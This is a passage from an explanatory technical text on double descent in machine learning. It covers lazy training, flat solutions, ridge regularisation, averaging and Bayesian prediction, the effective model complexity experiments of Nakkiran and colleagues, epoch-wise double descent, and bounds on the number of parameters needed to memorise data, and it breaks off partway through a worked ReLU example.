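The proofs above cover models that are linear in the weights they train. The main link to neural networks is lazy training, in which a network has so many parameters that training hardly changes any of them. If θ₀ is the list of starting weights and b the change during training, then

f(x; θ₀ + b) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + b·∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The gradient at θ₀ serves as a fixed list of p features, and training becomes linear regression on those features. Gradient descent on squared loss then leads to the exact fit that changes the weights least, which is a minimum-norm solution for b.

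Hastie and colleagues need two steps to get from a network to their formulas. The first replaces the network with its linear approximation, which other researchers have proved accurate under certain conditions. The second replaces the gradient features with normally distributed ones that have the same correlations. This second step relies on a hypothesis, which mathematicians have proved for some random-feature models. Hastie and colleagues proved it for a φ with no linear part, and obtained the same limiting error as for independent features.

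Lazy training describes a network at the peak poorly because it assumes far more parameters than the data require, and a network at the peak has barely enough. Most practical networks also learn their features during training, which Zhao gives as a reason not to apply the linear formula to them directly. For example, the formula implies that a very large model with independent features does no better than predicting zero, which is untrue of large image classifiers.

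Another explanation, which doesn't assume lazy training, is based on how much of the space of possible weights each kind of solution takes up. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights hardly raise the training loss. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that once many weight settings fit the data, the loss no longer determines which one training finds, and training tends to find whichever kind takes up the most volume. As parameters are added, flat solutions take up a growing share of the volume. They also tend to be simpler, because weights that don't need precise values take fewer bits to store.

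To measure flatness, Wilson uses effective dimensionality:

N_eff = λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + …

The λᵢ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and α is a fixed positive number. A sharply curved direction adds nearly 1 to N_eff and a flat one adds nearly 0, so N_eff is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. In a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, N_eff rose with the network's width up to the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test loss.

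Experiments cited by Wilson provide some independent support for the volume argument. Researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss, and the resulting networks predicted new data about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. This suggests that solutions that generalise well are common among those that fit the training data, at least in networks small enough for random search to work.

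The argument is still a conjecture for deep networks, and Wilson calls the reason larger models favour simple solutions "a fascinating open question". Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled, and one can construct flat solutions that predict badly. Even for linear models, the argument needs an extra assumption, because adding a feature can't lower any of the curvatures that make up N_eff. With a fixed α and features on a fixed scale, N_eff therefore can't fall as the model grows. The test error still falls, because the smallest non-zero singular values move away from zero.

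The link between simplicity and test error has a firmer basis. Wilson gives a theorem for a model that a program of k bits can describe. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where error is the share of examples misclassified. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a description of about 1,400 bits guarantees a gap between training and test error of no more than 10 percentage points. A network that has memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 needs at least 166,000 bits, and the bound then exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Researchers have used bounds of this kind to guarantee a test error below 16.6% for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters. The theorem shows that a compressible network must predict well if it fits its training data. It doesn't explain why training finds a compressible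 network, or why networks at the peak should be harder to compress.

### Removing the peak with a ridge penalty

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error on the training set. Least squares multiplies the labels by 1/s, while ridge regression multiplies them by s/(s² + nλ), which stays small even when s is close to zero. In the two-feature example at the start of this section, setting nλ = 0.01 lowers the factor for the weak direction from about 200 to 0.5 and leaves the factor for the strong direction at about 0.5.

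Hastie and colleagues derive the best λ for large models with independent features. In the notation used above, it is

λ = (C + σ²)γ/B,

so the penalty should be stronger when there is more noise or omitted signal. Applied to the worked example, their formula gives an expected test error of about 1.04 with 20 features, 1.03 with 100, 1.02 with 200 and 0.94 with 1,000. The peak has disappeared, and the error falls gently all the way.

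At p = 100 the best λ is 9.4, which is strong enough to shrink even the best-measured direction to about 30% of its least-squares value. A random 100 of the 1,000 features carry little information about the label, so the model does best by predicting close to zero. With all 1,000 features the penalty makes almost no difference, because the minimum-norm solution already has small weights.

In practice nobody knows the true weights or the noise, so λ has to be chosen from the data. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to all the others, does as well as using the best λ when n and p are large. A λ that is too small may not remove the peak, and d'Ascoli and colleagues still saw one at n = p with a small fixed penalty. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty.

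Hastie and colleagues find that when the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, the best ridge penalty λ approaches zero for very large models. The noise in the features already keeps the singular values away from zero, so an exact fit is as good as any ridge fit.

### Averaging many fits

Averaging the predictions of several models removes the part of the error that differs between them. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that averaging suppresses the peak at n = p, where much of the error comes from the random features or starting weights. It barely affects the peak at n = d, because every model fits the same noisy labels and so has much the same error.

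Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested averaging on deep networks in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of varying widths on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with either 20% or 100% of the labels replaced by random classes. At each width, they compared eight networks trained in the ordinary way with an approximation to a Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian prediction averages over all possible weight settings, counting a setting more if it fits the data better and was more plausible beforehand.

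No one can calculate that average exactly for a deep network. Cheng and Spiegel approximated it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every training step so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings. They ran eight chains at each width, took ten sets of predictions from each chain, and averaged the class probabilities.

When labels are entirely random, there is nothing to learn, and the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of one-tenth. The cross-entropy loss is then ln 10, or 2.303 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). At width 14, near the interpolation threshold, the Bayesian average also had a test loss of 2.303 nats. The single networks had memorised the random labels and made confident predictions from them, so their average loss was 8.659 nats, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability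 of about 1 in 5,800.

The single networks' loss peaked near the threshold at both noise levels, while the Bayesian average had no marked peak at either. To interpret this, Cheng and Spiegel prove that a single network's excess test loss is at most the sum of four terms:

- a term for the mismatch between the true distribution and the closest one the network can represent
- the smallest worst-case cost of having to learn the parameters from data
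- the extra cost of an imperfect choice of prior, meaning the plausibility given to each weight setting beforehand
- the largest gap between a single fitted network and the Bayesian prediction

The mismatch is zero for random labels, since a network whose last layer is all zeros gives every class a probability of one-tenth. The term for learning the parameters can't fall when a larger class of models contains the smaller one, so it can't by itself explain the second descent. The most likely main cause of the peak is therefore the gap between single networks and the Bayesian prediction. This argument isn't a proof, because the sum is only an upper limit and the experiments didn't measure every term. The sampling was also approximate, though running the chains longer changed the loss by less than 0.02 nats at the widths checked.

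The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of averaging many predictions, because the Bayesian approximation adds noise during training and uses a prior that discourages large weights. To test averaging alone, Cheng and Spiegel averaged ordinary networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training images. With 20% label noise, averaging 32 or 64 networks removed the peak in classification error. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks made the peak in test loss smaller but did not remove it. More networks might have removed it, but the result suggests that the prior and the added noise also help remove the peak.

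### A threshold without a peak

A model can have an interpolation threshold without a peak in test error. Averaging 32 networks removed the peak in the 20% experiment, but the averaged model still had a threshold, because the average fits the training labels almost perfectly when each network does. In linear regression, if the labels have no noise and the model includes every relevant feature, C + σ² is zero and the noise multiplier has no effect. As n increases with p fixed, test error then falls steadily to zero at n = p and stays there, even though p is still the largest number of examples with arbitrary labels that the model can normally fit.

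In ridge regression, the penalty prevents training from reaching an exact fit, so that training procedure has no threshold. The penalty does not change the number of parameters needed for an exact fit, since 100 independent features can still fit 100 examples exactly if the penalty is set to zero. An experimenter therefore has to measure training error directly to find the threshold.

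## Effective model complexity and the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues

Measuring training error locates the threshold for one dataset and one way of training. Nakkiran and colleagues generalised this measurement into a quantity called effective model complexity (EMC). They proposed that test error behaves unusually when EMC is close to the number of training examples. Their experiments used deep image classifiers and translation models, whereas Belkin and colleagues had tested neural networks with a single hidden layer.

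### The definition and the hypothesis

A training procedure T takes a set S of labelled examples and returns a trained model T(S). The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training. For examples drawn from a distribution D and a small tolerance ε,

EMC(T) = the largest n for which E[Error_S(T(S))] ≤ ε,

where S contains n examples, Error_S is the average error on those same examples, and E is the average over possible draws of S. EMC is therefore the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly, on average. The interpolation threshold is the point where EMC equals n.

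For random Fourier features, EMC is the number of features. Nakkiran and colleagues varied both the number of features and the number of examples on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, and the peak in test error stayed where the two were equal. Deep networks have no such formula, so one has to train them to find their EMC.

Nakkiran and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1 and say they have no principled way to choose it. On CIFAR-10, this allows 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to be misclassified. The tolerance is especially loose when labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that recognises every image correctly has a training error of about 10%, so it roughly meets the tolerance without memorising any of the wrong labels.

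The tolerance of 0.1 does not suit the translation models. Nakkiran and colleagues define error for these models as the average cross-entropy loss, and they train with label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct word a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1. Even a model that did this perfectly would have a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which is just over the tolerance.

The hypothesis covers any change to the training procedure that raises EMC, such as adding parameters or training for longer:

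- If EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, the change lowers test error.
- If EMC is sufficiently larger than n, the change also lowers test error.
- If EMC is close to n, the change may lower or raise test error.

Nakkiran and colleagues call this hypothesis informal. They give no rule for what counts as "sufficiently" smaller or larger. The range in which extra complexity can hurt also varies with the data and the training procedure, in ways they do not fully understand.

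### Networks of increasing size

The image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. One family consisted of ResNet-18s with k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters in successive groups of layers; the standard ResNet-18 has k = 64. Nakkiran and colleagues trained each ResNet for 4,000 passes through the data with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The networks in the other family had five layers, four of them convolutional, and most were trained for 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent.

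The translation models were six-layer transformers, the architecture now common in language models. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers represent each word or part of a word. They trained each model for 80,000 steps, either on about 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from IWSLT'14, a dataset drawn from TED talks, or on 200,000 English–French pairs from a second dataset.

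| Data | Networks | Added label noise | Peak as size grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, five-layer | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, five-layer | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, five-layer | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| Translation | transformers | none | yes | no |

On CIFAR-10 without label noise, test error formed a plateau near the threshold, which grew into a peak as Nakkiran and colleagues added noise. In their longer post about the work, they describe the peak without added noise as much smaller and easy to miss.

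Among image classifiers trained without added label noise, the peak is clearest on CIFAR-100, and *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) also found a peak there. But some of the dataset's own labels are wrong or ambiguous. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, left CIFAR-100 out of their experiments because it has many more such labels than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

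Nakkiran and colleagues argue that label noise is only a convenient way to make a task hard for the network. If the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to discover, the network would face the same task as with random noise, and its test error should peak in the same way, even though a perfect classifier would make no errors. In the linear models, signal that the model leaves out has the same effect.

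Nakkiran and colleagues also found a peak without label noise in adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network. They trained ResNet-18s this way on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the error on altered test images peaked as the networks grew.

### Why the peak moves

Counting the weights in the five-layer family gives

p = 378k² + 152k + 10,

which matches the 1,558,026 parameters the authors report for k = 64. For CIFAR-10, the rule of one parameter per image would put the threshold between k = 11 and k = 12. The nK rule, which gives 500,000 parameters, would put it between k = 36 and k = 37. Each rule picks a single width. In the experiments, the threshold moved when the authors changed the labels or the training procedure, although n, K and the family of networks stayed the same.

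Label noise moves the threshold to larger networks because a random wrong label can't be predicted from the image. With 20% noise, about 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. Even if the images fully determined the correct labels, recording which labels are wrong and what replaced them would take about 68,000 bits. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reproduced the shift with ResNet-18s, and the peak in test error moved with the threshold.

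Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image. Here, the alterations were shifts of up to four pixels in each direction and left-to-right flips, which allow 162 versions of each image. A wrongly labelled image keeps its wrong label in every version, so the network has to learn that label for all of them. With augmentation, the five-layer networks had to be larger to reach the threshold, and the peak in test error also moved to larger networks.

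Adding training examples also moves the threshold, because there is more to fit. Changing the optimiser also moves the peak. In every case Nakkiran and colleagues observed, changes that moved the threshold moved the peak in the same direction.

Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that two classical measures of complexity cannot locate the peak. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the models in a class can match random labels on a given set of inputs. Neither depends on the real labels or the training procedure, so neither changes when someone adds label noise or trains for longer.

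This argument is convincing, and it also applies to the minimum number of parameters needed to memorise every possible labelling. That minimum depends on the architecture and the inputs, so label noise can't change it. At most one of the peak's many positions could therefore coincide with that minimum.

### When more examples make predictions worse

More training examples normally improve predictions, but they also move the peak in test error to larger models, so a model that was past the peak can end up on it. Nakkiran and colleagues found this with transformers trained on parts of the German–English dataset. Test loss was generally lower with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000, but it was higher for a range of intermediate model sizes.

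The formula of Belkin, Hsu and Xu for linear regression shows the same effect. Suppose a model has 100 features that include everything relevant, the squared true weights add up to 1, and the noise variance is 0.04. The expected test error is:

- 0.58 with 50 examples
- 3.98 with 98 examples
- 0.08 with 200 examples

Nearly doubling the data from 50 to 98 examples makes the error almost seven times as large, because the model goes from having twice as many features as examples to barely being able to fit them. Doubling the data again moves the model well past this threshold, to about twice as many examples as features.

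The effect was weaker for the five-layer image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with label noise, training on two or even four times as many images did not improve test error for some ranges of network width. Smaller and larger networks did benefit from the extra images.

These results rule out some natural conjectures. Nakkiran and colleagues give two examples. The first is that if training works for a network of width W, it works at least as well for width W + 1. The second is that if training works with n samples, it works at least as well with n + 1.

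### Test error over the course of training

Training for longer raises effective model complexity (EMC), because the network has more time to fit its examples. If the hypothesis is right, a large network's test error should pass through a peak during a single training run. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this using ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and data augmentation.

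During training, the large networks' test error fell, rose until they had nearly fitted the training set, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In networks too small to fit the data, it kept falling. The large networks showed the same pattern with three optimisers and three ways of adjusting the step size.

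The most direct evidence for EMC comes from plotting test error against both network width and training time. With 15% label noise, the high test errors form a ridge. Nakkiran and colleagues report that this ridge exactly matches the line where training error reaches about zero. Wide networks reach that line earlier in training than narrow ones, so the position of the peak depends on both width and training time.

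Stephenson and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18s of four widths and label noise between 0% and 10%, averaging ten runs for each combination. Without label noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. A second descent appeared only above about 2.5% noise, and was clear only in the two widest networks (k = 64 and k = 92).

### Early stopping

Early stopping uses the network from an earlier point in training instead of the final one, ideally the point with the lowest test error. Nakkiran and colleagues found that stopping at this ideal point removes the peak in most of their settings. This fits the hypothesis, because EMC stays below n if training ends before the network reaches about zero training error. They also found no case in which more data hurt when they stopped training each model at its best point.

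One exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with data augmentation and no added label noise. Test error still rose and fell as the networks became wider, even when training of each network was stopped at its best point. Nakkiran and colleagues leave a full explanation of early stopping as an open question.

The common rule of stopping once held-out error no longer improves can end training during the rise and miss the second descent. How much this affects test error depends on the amount of label noise. For the standard ResNet-18, Stephenson and Lee found that training to the end gave the lowest test error with 2.5% to 5% label noise, but the first minimum was lower with 10%. Nakkiran and colleagues report a case with 10% noise where the final error was lower, so the noise level above which stopping at the first minimum is better probably depends on training details such as the optimiser.

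Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent has little practical importance because early stopping and suitable regularisation normally prevent it. They suggest this may be why studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size generally do not find it. But the amount of regularisation matters, since Nakkiran and colleagues still saw a peak in five-layer networks with a small penalty on the weights.

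### What causes the peak during training

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the training-time peak to EMC passing n. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue instead that a model learns some parts of its task faster than others, and that each part has its own U-shaped error curve. When these curves reach their minimums at different times, their sum can fall, rise and fall again.

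They prove this for linear regression with many more examples than features. Let feature i have variance vᵢ, true weight wᵢ and step size ηᵢ, and let the label noise have variance σ². After t steps of gradient descent starting from zero, the expected test error is approximately σ² plus, for each feature,

vᵢwᵢ²(1 − ηᵢvᵢ)^(2t) + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − ηᵢvᵢ)^t)².

The left-hand term is the signal the model has not yet learned, which shrinks with time. The right-hand term is the noise it has fitted, which grows. Both change faster when ηᵢvᵢ is larger, so the model learns high-variance features first.

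For example, suppose there are two features with vᵢwᵢ² = 1, the noise level is high (σ²/n = 0.5), and ηᵢvᵢ is 0.1 for the fast feature and 0.001 for the slow one. Leaving out the constant σ², the error starts at 2 and falls to 1.31 after about 10 steps. It then rises to 1.41 by step 40, as the model fits noise through the fast feature before it has learned much from the slow one. As the model learns the slow feature, the error falls to 0.83 at about step 1,100, then rises again and settles at 1.

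If the slow feature gets a step size 100 times as large, both curves reach their lowest points at about step 10. The peak disappears and the lowest error is 0.67 instead of 0.83. This model has only two weights and could never fit a large training set exactly, so a peak during training doesn't require EMC to reach n.

Heckel and Yilmaz applied the same idea to CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In a five-layer network, the final layer learned faster than the convolutional layers. Giving that layer a smaller step size removed the peak and lowered the best test error. In ResNet-18, they removed the peak by using smaller step sizes in the second half of the network.

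Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reached a similar explanation by calculating the test error of a large linear model throughout training. In their main example, the model learned some features 100 times faster than others. A strong penalty on the weights prevented overfitting, a medium one gave a single U-shaped test error curve, and a weak one gave double descent. A ResNet-18 trained with 15% label noise showed the same three patterns. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to two-layer linear networks and derives a necessary condition for the peak.

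Two experiments by Stephenson and Lee also suggest that some useful features are slow to learn. They used principal component analysis, which ranks patterns of pixels by how much they vary across the training images, and kept only the top 100 patterns. ResNet-18 could still fit the training set, but its test error no longer had a second descent. Its predictions were also worse, so the discarded patterns had carried useful information.

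In the other experiment, they trained the network normally, but at each point they replaced the weights of its last layer with an approximation to the values those weights would reach after unlimited training. This removed the peak at every noise level they tried, up to 40%, and test error was no higher than with normal training.

Uneven class sizes may have a similar effect. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained large networks to sort simulated particle collisions into four types. Test loss showed double descent during training when the types occurred in their natural, unequal proportions, but not when they were equally common. The paper suggests that imbalance changes how fast the network learns different features. However, the unbalanced dataset was also much larger, with 7 million collisions compared with 800,000 in the balanced one.

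Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise and tracked correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. By the parameter formula, the networks had about 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million parameters. The largest network learned only the correct labels during its first 100 passes through the data. It then learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000. After that, its test loss fell, although it still fitted the wrong labels.

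This order of learning could explain why test error in image classifiers peaks near zero training error, even if EMC does not cause the peak. Learning the wrong labels raises test error and removes the last of the training error at the same time.

By the end of training, all three networks fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well, but test loss fell again only in the largest, so fitting the wrong labels was not enough to produce a second descent. Kubo and colleagues suggest that a second descent also requires a network to process correctly and wrongly labelled images differently inside its layers. The smallest network separated the two kinds of image least, but the middle one separated them about as well as the largest, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

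### Does EMC predict where the peak will be?

A sceptic could call the hypothesis circular. An experimenter tests whether EMC has reached 50,000 by training the network on 50,000 images and checking whether training error is close to zero. The claim that test error peaks when EMC is near n therefore means that test error peaks when the network can barely fit its training set.

That claim is empirical, because training error and test error are measured on different examples. A model can reach the threshold without a peak in test error, as the image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 without label noise did. The hypothesis also correctly predicts which way the peak moves. Anything that makes the training set harder to fit should move it to larger models.

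EMC can't be used to predict the peak from a description of the architecture, because measuring it requires training the networks, and by then the training error already shows where the threshold is. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, propose effective dimensionality as a better guide to test error than the number of parameters, but it too can only be calculated after training, because it depends on the curvature of the trained network's loss.

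Allerbo and Schön object that EMC is often impossible to calculate, especially for models with many more parameters than examples. If a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its EMC is at least about 50,000, but finding the exact value would take more images. This makes it hard to test the part of the hypothesis about networks whose EMC is "sufficiently larger" than n. For example, the two smaller networks of Kubo and colleagues fitted their data without a second descent. Their EMC may have been too close to 50,000, but we can't tell from that dataset alone. Later researchers measured EMC directly by training networks on larger and larger samples.

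Stephenson and Lee call their last-layer experiment a counterexample because the number of examples the network could fit passed n without a peak in test error. But the hypothesis is loosely worded and allows test error to rise near the threshold without requiring it, so no experiment can contradict it just by failing to find a peak. This part of the hypothesis is therefore very hard to disprove.

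The prediction for models well past the threshold is more definite, and it fails for some linear models. For example, when a linear model gains features in order of importance, its test error can rise again even as EMC keeps growing. Nakkiran and colleagues limit their hypothesis to neural networks and natural data, so these linear models do not refute it. Stephenson and Lee looked for a similar rise in wide ResNet-18s and found none, though they note that their networks may have been too small to show it.

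Effective model complexity (EMC) cannot be used to predict how many parameters a network needs to memorise 50,000 images in 10 classes. It gives that number only after training, and the number is different for each combination of architecture, label noise, data augmentation, optimiser and training time.

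## Lower and upper bounds that grow in proportion to the number of examples

Theorists ask how many examples an architecture can always fit, whether or not training would find the right weights. An architecture here means the layers and connections of a network but not its weights. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) defines its memorisation capacity as the largest n such that, for any n distinct inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any labels y₁, …, yₙ, some setting of the weights gives f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for all i. The minimum parameter count for n examples is then the smallest p for which some architecture with p parameters has a capacity of at least n.

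Until 2020, every known construction used a number of parameters at least proportional to n, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) note in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*. The constant of proportionality depends on which points, labels and networks a theorem allows.

### Shattering one set and memorising every set

A class of models shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them with two labels. Straight lines in the plane shatter the corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any one corner from the other two. They don't shatter three points in a row, because no line puts the middle point on one side and the outer two on the other. They can't shatter any set of four points. The VC dimension of lines, the size of the largest set they can shatter, is therefore 3, and for hyperplanes in d dimensions it is d + 1. But the memorisation capacity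 of lines is only 2, because they can't shatter every set of three distinct points.

A class has VC dimension at least n if it can label some set of n points in every way, while memorisation requires this of every set of n points. The gap between the two can be unlimited. The one-parameter model based on the sign of sin(bx) has infinite VC dimension, which Zhao gives as a warning against equating VC dimension with parameter count. Yet it can't memorise the four points 1, 2, 3 and 4, because it can't give them the labels +, +, −, +. The first three labels require b to lie between π/3 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π. Then 4b lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the fourth label can't be +.

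An architecture's memorisation capacity is at most its VC dimension, because a network with too few parameters to shatter even one set of n points can't memorise every such set. An upper bound on VC dimension therefore gives a lower bound on the number of parameters needed, but it can't show that a given number is enough.

This lower bound is loose for modern networks, most of which use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(t, 0). Mehrabian (2017) and co-authors proved that a ReLU network with p weights and L layers has a VC dimension at most proportional to pL log p, and that some networks come close to this limit. With a fixed number of layers, memorising n points then takes at least about n/log n parameters. If the number of layers can grow with p, the bound falls to about √n, or 224 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, ignoring constants. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity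 of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, call the VC bound relatively weak because it uses only the existence of one shattered set.

### Two random labels per weight

The oldest result concerns a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. It has d weights. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2ⁿ labellings of n points such a unit can produce. If every d of the points are linearly independent, the number is

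C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

The proof adds one point at a time. Each labelling of the first n points that the unit can produce allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both labels exactly when a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because tilting that hyperplane slightly can put the point on either side. Hyperplanes through the new point have one fewer dimension to vary in, so there are C(n, d − 1) such labellings. Hence C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1), and the formula follows.

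When n is at most d, the formula gives all 2ⁿ labellings. When n = 2d, it gives half of them, such as 8 of the 16 labellings of four points when d = 2. Cover therefore put the capacity of a threshold unit at two random patterns per weight. For large n, the fraction falls abruptly near n = 2d. With 50,000 points and random binary labels, a unit with 25,000 weights has an even chance of fitting them. With 24,500 weights the chance of fitting them is about four in a million, and with 25,500 weights the chance of failure is about the same.

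This is the same factor of two that *The Rules-and-Facts Model* found for random labels under hinge loss. It applies to typical labellings, but memorisation requires being able to fit every labelling. A threshold unit needs 50,000 weights to fit every labelling of 50,000 such points.

### Hidden layers and points in general position

Points in d dimensions are in general position if no hyperplane contains more than d of them. Baum (1988) proved in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* that a network with one hidden layer of n/d threshold units, rounded up, can produce every two-class labelling of n such points. Some labellings need that many units. Each unit has about d weights, so the network has about n parameters.

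Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) give a short version of the construction in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*. Because the points are in general position, the hyperplane through any d points with label 1 misses every other point. Two threshold units have their boundaries just either side of this hyperplane, and the difference between their outputs is 1 in the thin slab between the boundaries and 0 elsewhere, so two units are enough to fit d points. Only the points with the rarer label need such units, and there are at most n/2 of them, so the total is again about n/d units.

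Bubeck and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks and real-valued labels, using four times as many units. Four ReLU units can produce v·x inside a slab, for any vector v, and 0 at every data point outside it. Matching d labels then means solving d linear equations for the d entries of v. The construction needs very large weights because the slabs have to be thin. For random points on a sphere, they estimate that the total size of the weights is more than n times the smallest attainable.

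A network can need far more units when the points are not in general position. Suppose all the points lie on one line and their labels alternate between 0 and 1. The output must alternately rise and fall from each point to the next, so it must bend at least n − 2 times. A ReLU unit adds at most one bend along a line, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least n − 2 units, as Yun and colleagues prove. With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, that is 49,998 units, compared with 68 in the construction for general position.

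Photographs can violate the assumption of general position. All images whose top-left pixel has the largest possible red value lie on one hyperplane, so a dataset with more than d such images is not in general position. Adding a tiny random number to every pixel value would restore general position with probability one.

Baum also suggested that threshold networks with two hidden layers might need only about √n units, though still about n weights. This is difficult because a threshold unit outputs only whether its input exceeds a threshold. A layer of m threshold units divides a line into at most m + 1 segments, and later layers receive the same input for any two points in the same segment. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations*, avoided the problem by assuming that the inputs have length 1 and lie at least a certain distance apart. Under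 these assumptions, a deep network with no extremely narrow layers can fit every assignment of two labels if it has at least Cn(log n)⁵ connections beyond its second layer, where C is a constant.

Vershynin's theorem establishes nearly linear growth for very large n, but it gives no useful count for CIFAR-10, because (log n)⁵ is about 148,000 when n = 50,000. Rajput and colleagues (2021) later showed in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* that about n + d/δ parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where δ is the smallest distance between two points.

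### Why some sets need n/2 parameters

Baum used Cover's formula to show that threshold networks need at least n/log₂ n weights to produce every labelling of n points, which is about 3,200 weights for 50,000 points. Sontag (1997) proved a much larger lower bound in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters*. It applies to certain families of analytic functions, which are very smooth, including networks with a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid.

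For any such network with p parameters, there are sets of 2p + 2 points that it can't shatter. If it shatters every set of n points in general position, then n is at most 2p + 1, and so

p ≥ (n − 1)/2.

The sets that the network can't shatter remain unshatterable when each point moves slightly in any direction, so excluding exact alignments doesn't rule them out. For functions made of several analytic pieces, such as ReLU networks, Sontag proved a slightly weaker bound that still grows in proportion to n.

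This differs greatly from the VC bound. A deep ReLU network with p parameters may shatter some well-chosen set of nearly p² points, but there are always other sets, of size proportional to p, that it can't shatter.

If the labels can be any real numbers, the lower bound rises to one parameter for each number the network must fit. *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* (2024) proves this for networks with smooth activations by treating the network as a map from its p weights to its nK outputs on the training set. When p is less than nK, the possible outputs have zero volume in nK dimensions, just as a smooth curve has no area, so almost every list of targets lies outside this set. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) uses a similar dimension argument for ReLU networks.

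This makes Belkin and colleagues' equation count a theorem for arbitrary real targets. The theorem doesn't apply to classification, because lists of 0s and 1s are a vanishingly small part of all possible targets and could all lie in the exceptional set.

### A network with 2n + d parameters

The construction by Zhang and colleagues needs no general position. It fits any real labels on any n distinct points, using one hidden layer of n ReLU units that all receive the same weighted sum of the input:

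f(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

The network has 2n + d parameters: the d entries of the vector a, the n numbers bⱼ and the n weights wⱼ. The proof gives suitable values in three steps.

1. Project the points onto a line. Choose a so that the numbers tᵢ = a·xᵢ are all different. Two points share a number only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them. Each pair of points therefore rules out one hyperplane of directions, and finitely many hyperplanes can't fill the space, so almost any a works. Number the points so that t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ.
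2. Place one kink before each point, so that b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < bₙ < tₙ. Unit j outputs zero up to bⱼ and then rises steadily. At point i, only units 1 to i have a non-zero output.
3. Solve for the weights. The equation for point 1 contains only w₁, and the equation for each later point i contains one new unknown, wᵢ. Its coefficient is tᵢ − bᵢ, which is positive, so each equation has exactly one solution once the earlier weights are known.

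As an example, take the corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with labels 1, 0, 0 and 1. No straight line separates the corners labelled 1 from those labelled 0. The direction a = (1, 2) projects the corners to 0, 1, 2 and 3. With kinks at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the equations are:

- 0.5w₁ = 1
- 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0
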